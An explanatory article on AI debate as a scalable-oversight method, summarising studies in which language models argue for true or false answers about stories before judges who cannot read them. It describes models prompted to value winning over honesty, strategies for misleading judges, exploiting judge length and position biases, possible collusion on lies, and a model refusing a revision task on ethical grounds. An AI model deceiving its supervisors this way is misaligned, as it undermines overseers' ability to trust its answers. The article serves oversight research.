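# Does Making AI Debaters More Persuasive Help Judges Find the Truth?

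## Debate, consultancy and the question of persuasive debaters

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Developers can also train or select debaters by how often they win. This makes debaters more persuasive, but a persuasive argument can support a false answer as well as a true one. The question is whether judges pick the correct answer more often when debaters are rewarded for convincing them.

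The question matters most when the supervisor cannot check the answer directly. Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the outputs they prefer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Scalable oversight is the search for supervision methods that avoid this problem.

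### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using debate for this purpose comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI. The paper starts with the kinds of help a human supervisor can give. A person can show the system how to do some tasks. A person cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, but can recognise a good performance. For harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for anyone to notice unaided. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticism in turn. Debate lets two systems carry on that exchange until the human can decide.

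In the simplest version of debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks a winner, perhaps under the instruction to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Debate is mainly a training method, so after training a user can take an agent's answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have confidently made the wrong choice. The agents follow one line of dispute to a point that the judge can settle, without listing every consideration for and against each destination.

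All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, an agent that wants to win does best by telling the truth convincingly, but if it is false, rewarding wins would produce skilled liars. They considered whether it holds in any given setting an empirical question, and in 2018 they had little evidence. An analogy with complexity theory suggested that, under perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle much harder problems than those whose answers it could check alone. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only the few pixels they revealed, and they made no arguments in words. The contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

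### A debate about a science-fiction story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the debate game with language models on a reading test. To create an information gap, they let the debaters read a story but hid it from the judge, a design they took from Michael and colleagues.

The stories and questions came from QuALITY, a dataset for which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people read whole passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and write multiple-choice questions about them. Other people with limited time could answer only about half of the questions, so skimming was not enough. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds had got right. They also required unhurried readers to agree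 that each question was answerable and unambiguous. They used only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts, because general knowledge is of little use for questions about invented events.

Each QuALITY question has four options. Khan and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had rated the best distractor. A strong distractor also helps prevent debaters from conceding, which models trained with RLHF often do when they have to defend a hopeless answer. A debater that concedes reveals the right answer to the judge.

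One published transcript concerns the role of a character named Teena in the first two chapters. Both answers describe her as Eddie's friend and neighbour who goes hiking with him. In the correct answer, the two look for uranium, find no trace of radioactivity and enjoy lunch together, while in the distractor Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

Two copies of the same model argue for opposing answers. Their prompts differ only in the assigned answer and do not reveal which answer is correct. Each debate has three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater in each round. The debaters write at the same time, so neither sees the other's argument until the round ends. Their instructions are to give context in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer the opponent's attack in the third.

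- In round one, Debater A, who has the correct answer, quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby and then, after a morning's search, giving up. Debater B quotes Eddie explaining what happens inside an atomic pile and presents this as a lesson during the hike. A judge without the story has little reason to doubt either account.
- In round two, Debater A replies that Eddie gives the explanation at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. Debater B accuses A of focusing too narrowly on prospecting and lunch, and adds another of Eddie's explanations.
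- In round three, Debater A repeats the order of events. Debater B now plays down the timing of the lesson and argues that Teena goes on learning from Eddie throughout the story.

The judge then reads the whole transcript and chooses. Human judges also state how confident they are and write down their reasons. Khan and colleagues selected this transcript as an example of a successful debate, so it illustrates how debate can work but doesn't show how often it does. In a variant called interactive debate, the judge can question the debaters between rounds.

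Judges can trust verified quotations because a program checks them against the story. A debater marks each quotation with tags, and the program looks for the same string of words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels a match as verified and anything else as unverified. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotes. When the researchers relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified, the accuracy of model judges hardly changed, which showed that they were ignoring the instruction. They followed it after the researchers made the prompt stricter.

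The tool checks only a quotation's wording. Eddie's talk about atomic piles is a real passage, so it passes even when a debater places it in the wrong scene, and the judge relies on the opponent to supply the right one. Without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit that answer. Khan and colleagues tested how much the tool contributed, using GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, as both debater and judge. Judge accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and rose well above that of the standard version when they could quote but not argue. This means that free-form argument alone helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because they considered them closer to how people would really use language models.

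### The same question with one adviser

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question it. The even split gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one person also deals with one expert who may be unreliable. Consultancy is harsher than ordinary use of an assistant, which may well be right more than half the time.

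Suppose a consultant has to defend the isotope answer about Teena. In the first round it writes up to 300 words, supported by quotes that pass through the same tool. The judge asks a question, and the consultant replies in up to 300 more words. After three rounds the transcript has up to 900 words, the same limit as in a debate, where two debaters share it. The judge then picks one of the two answers. In some runs, a model asks the questions and a person judges the finished transcript.

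Nobody in this exchange has a reason to mention the dinner. The judge could ask when Eddie gave his explanation, but would first have to suspect that the timing mattered, and the consultant would then look for the reply that best protects its answer. Its instructions make winning "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The interactive debaters have the same instruction, but each faces an opponent who has also read the story.

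### The floor and the ceiling

Khan and colleagues placed debate and consultancy between two other measurements. One is the naive baseline, in which the judge sees only the question and the two answers. Model judges scored 48% and human judges 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The stories are freely available online and may have been in the models' training data, but the models' near-chance score suggests that they did not remember the stories.

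At the other end, a model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges this way. They relied on the 89% that QuALITY's annotators had scored on its hard questions, and expected people to do at least that well on the study's more strictly filtered set.

The two figures give a scale for any method of helping the judge:

share of the gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − naive accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the story − naive accuracy)

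With a floor of 48% and a ceiling of 92.5%, a method that raised the judge's accuracy to 70% would recover about half the gap.

### Results before 2024

The first attempts to test debate on QuALITY used human writers, and the results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired freelancers to read the stories and write short arguments for a correct or an incorrect answer, each with one to three excerpts. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer each question using the story alone, the story and excerpts, or the story, excerpts and arguments. The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments brought no clear gain. The researchers suspected that the format was to blame, because the opposing arguments were written independently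 and neither exposed the other's weaknesses.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues followed this up in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers wrote a rebuttal to each existing argument, and 16 judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgement. With only a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges who saw the story and excerpts were correct 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments and rebuttals were correct 72.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments and rebuttals did not help under a stronger incentive to abstain either. Weak writing is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers rated a sample of the writing above 7 out of 10 on average.

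These null results are narrower than the titles suggest. The judges could look at the story themselves, if only briefly, and the comparison group already had the excerpts the writers had picked. The two studies therefore measured how much arguments add to well-chosen quotations for a hurried reader. They added roughly nothing, which fits the later finding by Khan and colleagues that a model judge did better with quotes alone.

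Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge altogether and made the exchange live. Most of their 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation, and the judge could comment, ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges competed on a leaderboard under the following score:

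score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge assigns to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stops immediately scores −1 at even odds and 0 if certain of the correct answer. Judges therefore do best by reporting their honest confidence and stopping when further argument is unlikely to help.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When the same study replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive as well as people, or that they had not worked hard enough on its prompts. They also noticed that judges did better in debate and worse in consultancy with the more skilled human debaters than with GPT-4.

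That pattern is weak evidence for a trend. It comes from only two levels of skill, one human and one machine, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. The conditions were also not perfectly matched, because the team added consultancy and the AI debaters only partway through data collection. A proper test would need many debaters with different levels of persuasiveness, which language models make possible.

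Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that when two models argue for opposing answers to a question about a story, a judge who cannot read the story answers more accurately as the debaters become more persuasive. They also found that with a single consultant, the judge becomes less accurate as the consultant becomes more persuasive.

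## How persuasiveness was measured and increased

Khan and colleagues ranked debaters' persuasiveness by how often the judge sided with them, without using the answer key. Because they were testing whether persuasive debaters help judges find the truth, a score that depended on the correct answers would have built part of the result into the measurement. It also couldn't have been used on questions whose answers nobody knows.

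### Win rates

A match has two debaters, a judge and a set of questions with two answers each. Debater 1 argues for one answer to each question and Debater 2 argues for the other. Then

win rate of Debater 1 = questions on which the judge picks Debater 1's answer ÷ all questions

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater's win rate partly reflects which answers it was assigned. Khan and colleagues therefore had the two debaters swap answers and debate every question again, then averaged the two win rates. Debater 1 is more persuasive than Debater 2 if its average is above one half. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers.

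Two debaters can be equally persuasive but differ greatly in how much they help the judge. Suppose that, against the same opponent, debater X wins 90% of the time when arguing for correct answers and 30% when arguing for incorrect ones, while debater Y wins 60% of the time with either. Both average 60%, but only X is more persuasive when arguing for the truth. The definition of persuasiveness doesn't require highly rated debaters to resemble X, so an experiment can test whether persuasiveness and accuracy are linked.

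A consultant has no opponent. Its win rate is how often the judge accepts its assigned answer, averaged over cases where that answer is correct and cases where it is incorrect.

### From win rates to ratings

A win rate also depends on the opponent, since 60% against a strong debater means more than 60% against a weak one. Khan and colleagues turned to the Elo system, which chess players use to compare people who may never have met. It gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers:

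expected win rate of Debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Here *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two ratings. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, and a lead of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss. Solving for the ratings gives the gap that a win rate *w* implies:

*E*₂ − *E*₁ = 400 × log₁₀((1 − *w*) ÷ *w*)

In one match, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, debated GPT-4-Turbo. Each chose its arguments by best-of-N, GPT-3.5-Turbo from 8 candidates and GPT-4-Turbo from 32. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 18.1% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 262 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(0.819 ÷ 0.181)).

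A match between two debaters gives one estimate of the gap between them, but a tournament also connects them through matches against other debaters, and these routes give slightly different estimates. The table below uses the published win rates to follow one route, through Claude 1.3 and Claude 2.1, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

| Debater | Opponent | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's lead in points |
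|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | Claude 1.3 | 62.1% | 86 |
| Claude 1.3 | Claude 2.1, two critiques | 55.4% | 38 |
| Claude 2.1, two critiques | Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 63.1% | 93 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 53.5% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 49.5% | −3 |

These leads add up to 238 points, against 262 from the direct match. A gap of 238 would predict that GPT-3.5-Turbo wins about 20% of the time, close to the 18.1% it managed. No set of ratings can reproduce every result exactly, so Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimise

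cost = sum over all matches of (predicted win rate − observed win rate)²

They found the minimum with BFGS, a standard numerical optimisation method, and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the ratings to 1,000 random resamples of the data. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change any prediction, so they fixed the scale by setting the rating of Claude 2.1 without argument selection to zero.

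As a check, they also computed ratings with TrueSkill, a Bayesian system that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The two sets of ratings had correlations of at least 0.989 under each judge and produced the same rankings, so the choice of rating formula matters little. But both systems use the same win rates, so this check could not have revealed a problem with those win rates.

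To study truthfulness, Khan and colleagues did use the answer key, after the debates were over. They treated each debater as two players, one that always has the correct answer and one that always has the incorrect answer, and fitted a rating to each:

expected win rate of Debater 1 with correct answers = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ᴵ − *E*₁ᶜ)/400))

*E*₁ᶜ is Debater 1's rating when arguing for correct answers, and *E*₂ᴵ is Debater 2's rating when arguing for incorrect ones. A debater's truth advantage is its rating with correct answers minus its rating with incorrect ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the formula depends only on this difference. It predicts that the judge will be right half the time if the advantage is zero and 76% of the time if it is 200 points.

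Other researchers have split ratings in the same way to study other conditions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses Khan and colleagues' win rate and rates each model separately when it argues for the view it already held and when it argues against it.

### The tournament

The tournament had 20 debaters built from four base models. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each supplied seven versions, GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied five and Claude 1.3 one. The versions of a model differed in how many arguments or critiques they chose from. (Anyone repeating the experiment will find one GPT-3.5-Turbo version listed as using two critiques in the starting order and as best-of-2 in the results.)

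If every debater had met every other, there would have been 190 matches. Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss-style tournament instead, which needs far fewer because it mostly pairs debaters of similar strength:

1. List the debaters in a starting order. Khan and colleagues took theirs from smaller trial tournaments and assumed that every GPT-4-Turbo version would beat every Claude version, which turned out to be wrong.
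2. Pair each debater with the nearest one on the list that it has not yet met.
3. Play each match over all the questions, with both assignments of answers, and give the winner a point.
4. Sort the list by points and pair again.

The usual number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of players, rounded up, which is five for 20 players. The tournament stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round would have cost more than it was worth. It had 40 matches, each with 582 debates on 291 questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

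Swiss pairing occasionally produces a lopsided match. GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-8 had won its first two matches against other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, while GPT-4-Turbo best-of-32 had narrowly lost one to its best-of-16 version. Their records paired them in the third round, which produced the 18.1% result. Such matches help the fit because they compare debaters from the bottom and top of the scale directly.

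Khan and colleagues then measured judge accuracy separately. Each of the 20 debaters argued against a copy of itself on 400 questions that had not appeared in the tournament, and accuracy was the share of debates in which the judge picked the correct answer. Debating a copy keeps the two sides equally skilled, so a strong debater cannot win because its opponent is weak. Because the questions were new, a debater's luck with a particular story could not raise both its rating and its accuracy.

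Later studies have kept this approach but changed the details. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared few enough debaters that each could face all the others. Their judge reported its confidence as well as its choice. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and a debater won the question if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50%. A debater could therefore win a question by losing narrowly with the harder answer and winning clearly with the easier one. Arnesen and colleagues also converted each rating back into the chance of beating an average debater, which is easier to interpret than a point score.

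### Best-of-N

The tournament needed debaters with a wide range of skill. Khan and colleagues produced it mainly by having models write several arguments and keeping the most persuasive, with no training involved. In each round of a debate, best-of-N works as follows:

1. The debater reads the story and the transcript so far and writes *N* arguments. Each comes with private notes, in which the debater plans its case and picks out quotations. Only the argument goes forward.
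2. The quote tool labels the quotations as verified or unverified.
3. Each argument goes into its own copy of the transcript. The opponent's argument for the round is not available yet, so a fixed sentence takes its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. A preference model reads each copy. It is a language model with almost the same instructions as the judge, and like the judge it cannot see the story. It must respond with A or B only.
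5. The score is the log probability that the preference model gives to the letter of the debater's answer. If that letter is not among its five likeliest responses, the score is −100, which in practice rules the argument out.
6. The argument with the highest score enters the debate and the rest are thrown away.

In one published example, the debater has to show that Corrigan, the narrator of a story, does not regard a man called Gorb as a hero. Both candidate arguments quote Corrigan's suspicions about Gorb. Their log probabilities are −0.00015 and −0.048, or about 99.98% and 95.3%. The preference model would have accepted either argument, and the procedure keeps the one with the higher probability. Log probabilities make this ranking possible, since a verdict of A or B would be the same for both.

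The debater's opponent in step 3 makes no argument, so the score measures how convincing an argument is when nobody answers it. An argument that a good rebuttal would defeat could still score well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler best-of-4, in which the debating model compares its own candidate arguments.

As *N* grew, Khan and colleagues also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, from 0.4 for a single argument to 0.8 for up to 16 and 1.0 for 32. More variety gives the preference model more to choose from, but it can also produce worse arguments. GPT-4-Turbo's skill stopped rising after best-of-16, and Khan and colleagues suspected that the higher temperature was the cause.

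Before settling on this method, the researchers tried other ways to improve the debaters. Having the debaters write private notes before each argument raised ratings substantially for both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Showing Claude 2.1 eight transcripts of past debates with the winner marked helped slightly, but showing it 32 made it worse than showing it none. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, training it further on 1,063 arguments by the winning side in the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Whole stories were too long for the model to process during this training, so they kept only the passages around the quotations. The fine-tuned model debated better than the original GPT-3.5-Turbo but worse than Claude 2.0.

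### Critique-and-refinement

Some of the 20 debaters revised their arguments, either instead of choosing among several candidates or in addition to it. In critique-and-refinement, a critic model with access to the story writes several critiques of the debater's argument. A critique may point out a repeated quotation or suggest a better one. A preference model then scores each critique by the log probability it assigns to "yes" when prompted on whether the critique is helpful. The debater rewrites its argument using the critique with the highest score.

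A debater can combine the two methods. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and eight critiques writes four arguments, keeps the best, receives the best of eight critiques, writes four revisions and keeps the best of those. That takes 16 calls to the model, the same as best-of-16.

Critique-and-refinement made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N helped more for the same number of model calls. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8 won 57.3% of the time against the version that combined both methods, which used twice as many calls. Best-of-4 won 56.6% of the time against a version with 16 critiques.

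Khan and colleagues concluded that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. The failures they reported support this. The critic sometimes misquoted the story. When the debater had the wrong answer, the critic could make demands that no honest quotation would satisfy, and the debater then gave up its answer more often. Revised arguments sometimes mentioned the critique, which the judge was not supposed to know about. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused to revise an argument on ethical grounds, and the original was then used.

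The published algorithm suggests another reason. Best-of-N scores an argument by the chance that a reader without the story will pick the debater's answer, which is what decides the debate. Critiques are chosen for helpfulness, which is only indirectly related to winning. The revision then replaces the original argument without being compared to it, so the debater can lose a good argument to a bad revision.

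### Length and position

Model judges respond to features of a debate unrelated to its content, such as length, and a debater could raise its rating by exploiting them. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 aimed for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with the word count. The effect of length had already misled them about critique-and-refinement, which beat the unaided model in early trials but also made arguments much longer. They could not tell whether the refinement or the extra length had won the debates.

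The researchers strictly enforced a 150-word limit on debaters' arguments. The instructions asked for 100 words, and a program rejected any argument under 70 words or over the limit. To have enough valid arguments, they generated three candidates for every one they needed, so best-of-16 began with 48 drafts. If too few passed, they cut overlong ones to fit. Consultants aimed for 200 words and had to write at least 140. The limit reduces the effect of length without removing it, since an argument of 140 words can still beat one of 80 partly because it is longer. Debaters that used critiques tended to write arguments near the upper limit, but still did worse than best-of-N.

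A model judge also sometimes changes its verdict when the answer labels A and B are swapped, even though the arguments stay the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this most. GPT-4-Turbo did it less often, but was sometimes more than 98% confident in both of its contradictory verdicts. Khan and colleagues therefore had the judge read every transcript twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. They kept names and letters out of the debaters' instructions so that no argument referred to "Debater A" and a program could swap the labels safely.

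Judging the same debate with the answers in both orders corrects for the judge's preference for a letter, whereas making the debaters exchange answers requires new debates and corrects for some answers being easier to defend. The second reading was essential because the correct answer always came first in the original order, as Kenton and colleagues learned from the researchers. A judge that always chose A would have scored 100% on the original transcripts alone, but scores 50% once the swapped ones are included. Kenton and colleagues instead put the correct answer in a random position from the start and found that judging both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy.

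### Debaters that concede

Khan and colleagues advise against choosing the prompts and methods that give the highest accuracy, even though the purpose of debate is accurate judgement. Their main reason is that debaters with the wrong answer often concede, even when told not to.

Tournament ratings can expose a weakness that self-play accuracy misses. If a debater concedes whenever it has to argue for the wrong answer, the judge is right every time in self-play, so accuracy is 100%. But this works only because the debater knows the right answer and admits it, so it offers no protection against a model that is mistaken or wants to mislead. In a tournament, the same debater loses every debate in which it has to argue for the wrong answer, so its average win rate cannot exceed 50% even if it wins all the others.

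Khan and colleagues once gave the debater with the wrong answer its own instructions, with tips on how to deceive. Judges' accuracy went up, usually because the debater had admitted to defending the wrong answer. After that, both sides received the same instructions. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of all questions. Having the model begin by restating the answer it would defend helped, particularly with Claude 2.1. Changes that worked for Claude models did not always work for GPT models, so the team tested each change on both.

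If weaker debaters concede more often, concessions would raise judge accuracy for the lowest-rated debaters and make an upward trend harder to find. Concessions are therefore unlikely to explain the upward trend that Khan and colleagues reported. Choosing methods by accuracy would require knowing the correct answers.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses a Swiss-style tournament to select debating strategies under two kinds of rating. The persuasion rating rewards a strategy for beating its opponent. The truth rating treats the two debaters as a team and rewards them when the judge answers correctly, adjusted for question difficulty. The rest of the tournament is the same, so any difference in the resulting strategies comes from the rating.

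### The limits of a rating

A debater's rating depends on the judge. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the tournament transcripts again. In the match that GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-8 lost so heavily, its win rate was 18.1% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 25.3% with Claude 2.1 and 30.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. These win rates imply rating gaps of 262, 188 and 144 points for the same arguments. Weaker judges were less reliable at telling good arguments from bad ones, which narrowed the gaps.

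The debaters' ranking also changed with the judge. Claude 2.1 best-of-16 came fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues thought this was probably because GPT-4-Turbo had been the preference model for every debater that used best-of-N. When GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, the same model selected the arguments and decided the debate. Part of a high rating may therefore reflect arguments suited to GPT-4-Turbo rather than arguments that would persuade readers in general.

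They tested this by selecting arguments with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, while keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Judge accuracy fell and was less strongly linked to the persuasiveness ratings. The test is imperfect because they reused the original ratings, although changing the model that selected arguments may have changed how persuasive each debater was. GPT-4-Base also had a strong position bias, which would make its selections worse.

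A judge may also favour arguments written by models like itself. Kenton and colleagues found that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that this preference was the cause. Khan and colleagues looked for the same pattern among their three judges and found no clear sign of it.

Ratings are also relative to the pool of opponents. A score of 141 means 141 points above Claude 2.1 with no selection, in a pool of 20 debaters from four models, with a 150-word limit and a tool that verifies quotations. It can't be compared with a score of 141 from a different tournament. A single rating can't show whether a debater is better against some styles of argument than others, but the close agreement between the two routes in the table above suggests this was not a large problem here.

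Ratings from model judges also do not transfer neatly to people. Averaged over the model judges, Claude 2.1 best-of-4 was rated 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 was rated −60. Khan and colleagues expected this 139-point gap to show when people judged the two debaters, but the results were nearly the same for both.

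## When selecting for persuasiveness should favour the true answer

Best-of-N makes a debater win more often with whichever answer it defends. The judge benefits only if the debater gains more with correct answers than with incorrect ones. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, but selection can also favour the false answer.

### The equilibrium argument

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Neither agent has to lie in their game, since each picks its own answer and both may pick the same one.

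The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments can't choose which answer to defend, and one of them always has to defend a wrong one. The experiments therefore can't show whether debaters would become honest if they could choose, but they do test whether the true answer is easier to defend. If it is, a debater that can choose has a reason to be honest.

Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows why a false claim can be easy to refute. Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, so her count for at least one half has to be false. Bob points to that half, and Alice splits it again. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without counting the primes.

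In the theory, both agents have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and listed ways real debates could fall short of it. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, and may not be good enough judges. Outside self-play, an agent much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying, because once both agents become honest they may forget how to expose lies, and an agent that starts lying again would then win. No trained agent plays perfectly, either. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly perfect play would also be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

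In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether the central claim holds beyond statements that are easy to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. Khan and colleagues used stories with machine-verified quotations, which make checking easy, so their results bear on the second question, and only for debaters as persuasive as the models of the time.

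### From truth advantage to accuracy

In self-play, the Elo formula predicts judge accuracy from the truth advantage alone:

judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−truth advantage/400))

| Truth advantage (points) | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 300 | 85% |

Suppose a debater has a truth advantage of 100 points, which gives the judge 64% accuracy, and there are three ways to raise its two ratings by an average of 150 points. Adding 150 points to both ratings leaves accuracy at 64%. Adding 200 points to its rating with correct answers and 100 to its rating with incorrect ones raises accuracy to 76%. Swapping those two gains removes the advantage, and accuracy falls to 50%. More persuasion therefore helps the judge only if it widens the truth advantage, as Khan and colleagues found it did in their tournament.

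### A model of best-of-N

A simple model shows when selection widens the advantage. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Give every draft argument a score on the Elo scale, so that the difference between two scores predicts which argument wins. Let the scores of a debater's drafts follow a normal distribution, with mean *μ*ᶜ and standard deviation *σ*ᶜ for correct answers, and *μ*ᴵ and *σ*ᴵ for incorrect ones. On average, the best of *N* drafts lies *c* standard deviations above the mean, where *c* is 0 for one draft, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. After selection,

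truth advantage = (*μ*ᶜ − *μ*ᴵ) + *c* × (*σ*ᶜ − *σ*ᴵ)

If the persuasiveness of drafts has the same standard deviation for correct and incorrect answers, selection makes the debater more persuasive but doesn't help the judge. The correct answer's advantage grows only if its drafts vary more. The table shows one case where they vary more and one where they vary less, both starting from an advantage of 100 points.

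| Standard deviation, correct / incorrect | One draft | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 / 80 | 100 points, 64% | 141 points, 69% | 171 points, 73% |
| 80 / 120 | 100 points, 64% | 59 points, 58% | 29 points, 54% |

(The percentages come from average scores. Allowing for the luck that remains after selection would pull them slightly towards 50%.)

In both cases, best-of-16 selection adds 212 points to one side and 142 to the other. A tournament scored without the answer key would show about the same improvement in each, although judges become more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other.

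It isn't clear which case describes language models. A debater with the correct answer may have a decisive passage to quote, which some of its drafts will include and others will omit. Khan and colleagues found that when human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was the correct debater's poor choice of quotations, often when the story contained a much better one. The honest side therefore has plenty of room to improve. But a debater with a false answer may also have room to improve, because it can try many misleading framings, most of them weak and a few very effective. Irving and colleagues also expected a losing debater to take more risks, as a losing Go player does by starting a large fight, because only the result counts. They suggested having the judge award a graded score, so that a gamble that is bad on average would lower the debater's average score.

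Khan and colleagues' data seem to fit the unfavourable case. In best-of-16, the preference model's probabilities varied much more across the incorrect debater's drafts than across the correct debater's. Khan and colleagues concluded that there are many poor ways to argue for a wrong answer and that best-of-N filters them out. In the theoretical model, this would help the incorrect debater more, so accuracy would fall as *N* grew, but it rose.

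Part of the explanation may be that Khan and colleagues compared probabilities, which compress differences near certainty. Their two arguments about Gorb scored 99.98% and 95.3%, a gap of about 1,000 points on the Elo scale, while the gap between 20% and 70% is about 390 points. The preference model is overconfident, so the 1,000 figure shouldn't be taken literally. Still, arguments for correct answers that all score close to 100% could differ in strength more than their probabilities suggest.

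The persuasiveness of drafts may also not be normally distributed. Best-of-N depends on the best drafts, and a long tail of bad ones adds variation without improving the best. If half of the drafts for a false answer are useless, four drafts include at least one usable argument 94% of the time. Going from four drafts to sixteen then helps the dishonest debater avoid useless drafts only slightly more often, while the honest debater may still find better quotations.

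### What rebuttal may add

Best-of-N selects an argument without considering the opponent's reply, which can weaken a false argument more than a true one. In the debate about Teena, the isotope lesson looked plausible until the other debater said it took place at dinner. Best-of-N also selects the replies, and the honest debater can search the story for passages that actually contradict its opponent. In the unfavourable case above, best-of-16 reduced the honest side's advantage by 71 points. Accuracy would still rise if selecting better replies increased that advantage by more than 71 points.

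Khan and colleagues' evidence on rebuttal is mixed. From round to round, the preference model gave a lower probability to the incorrect debater's answer and a higher one to the correct debater's, as one would expect if replies exposed false arguments. But when they varied the length of debates from one round to six, extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. Judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly worse as a judge after the second. Neither debater answers the other in a one-round debate, so this test gives little reason to think rebuttal explains why accuracy rose with persuasiveness, though it clearly matters in some debates.

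### Selecting for the judge's weaknesses

Irving and colleagues admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds similar to training for deception". They considered rewarding both agents when both were honest, but without an independent definition of honesty, the agents could agree on a consistent set of lies. They kept the game zero-sum so that each agent has a reason to expose the other's lies.

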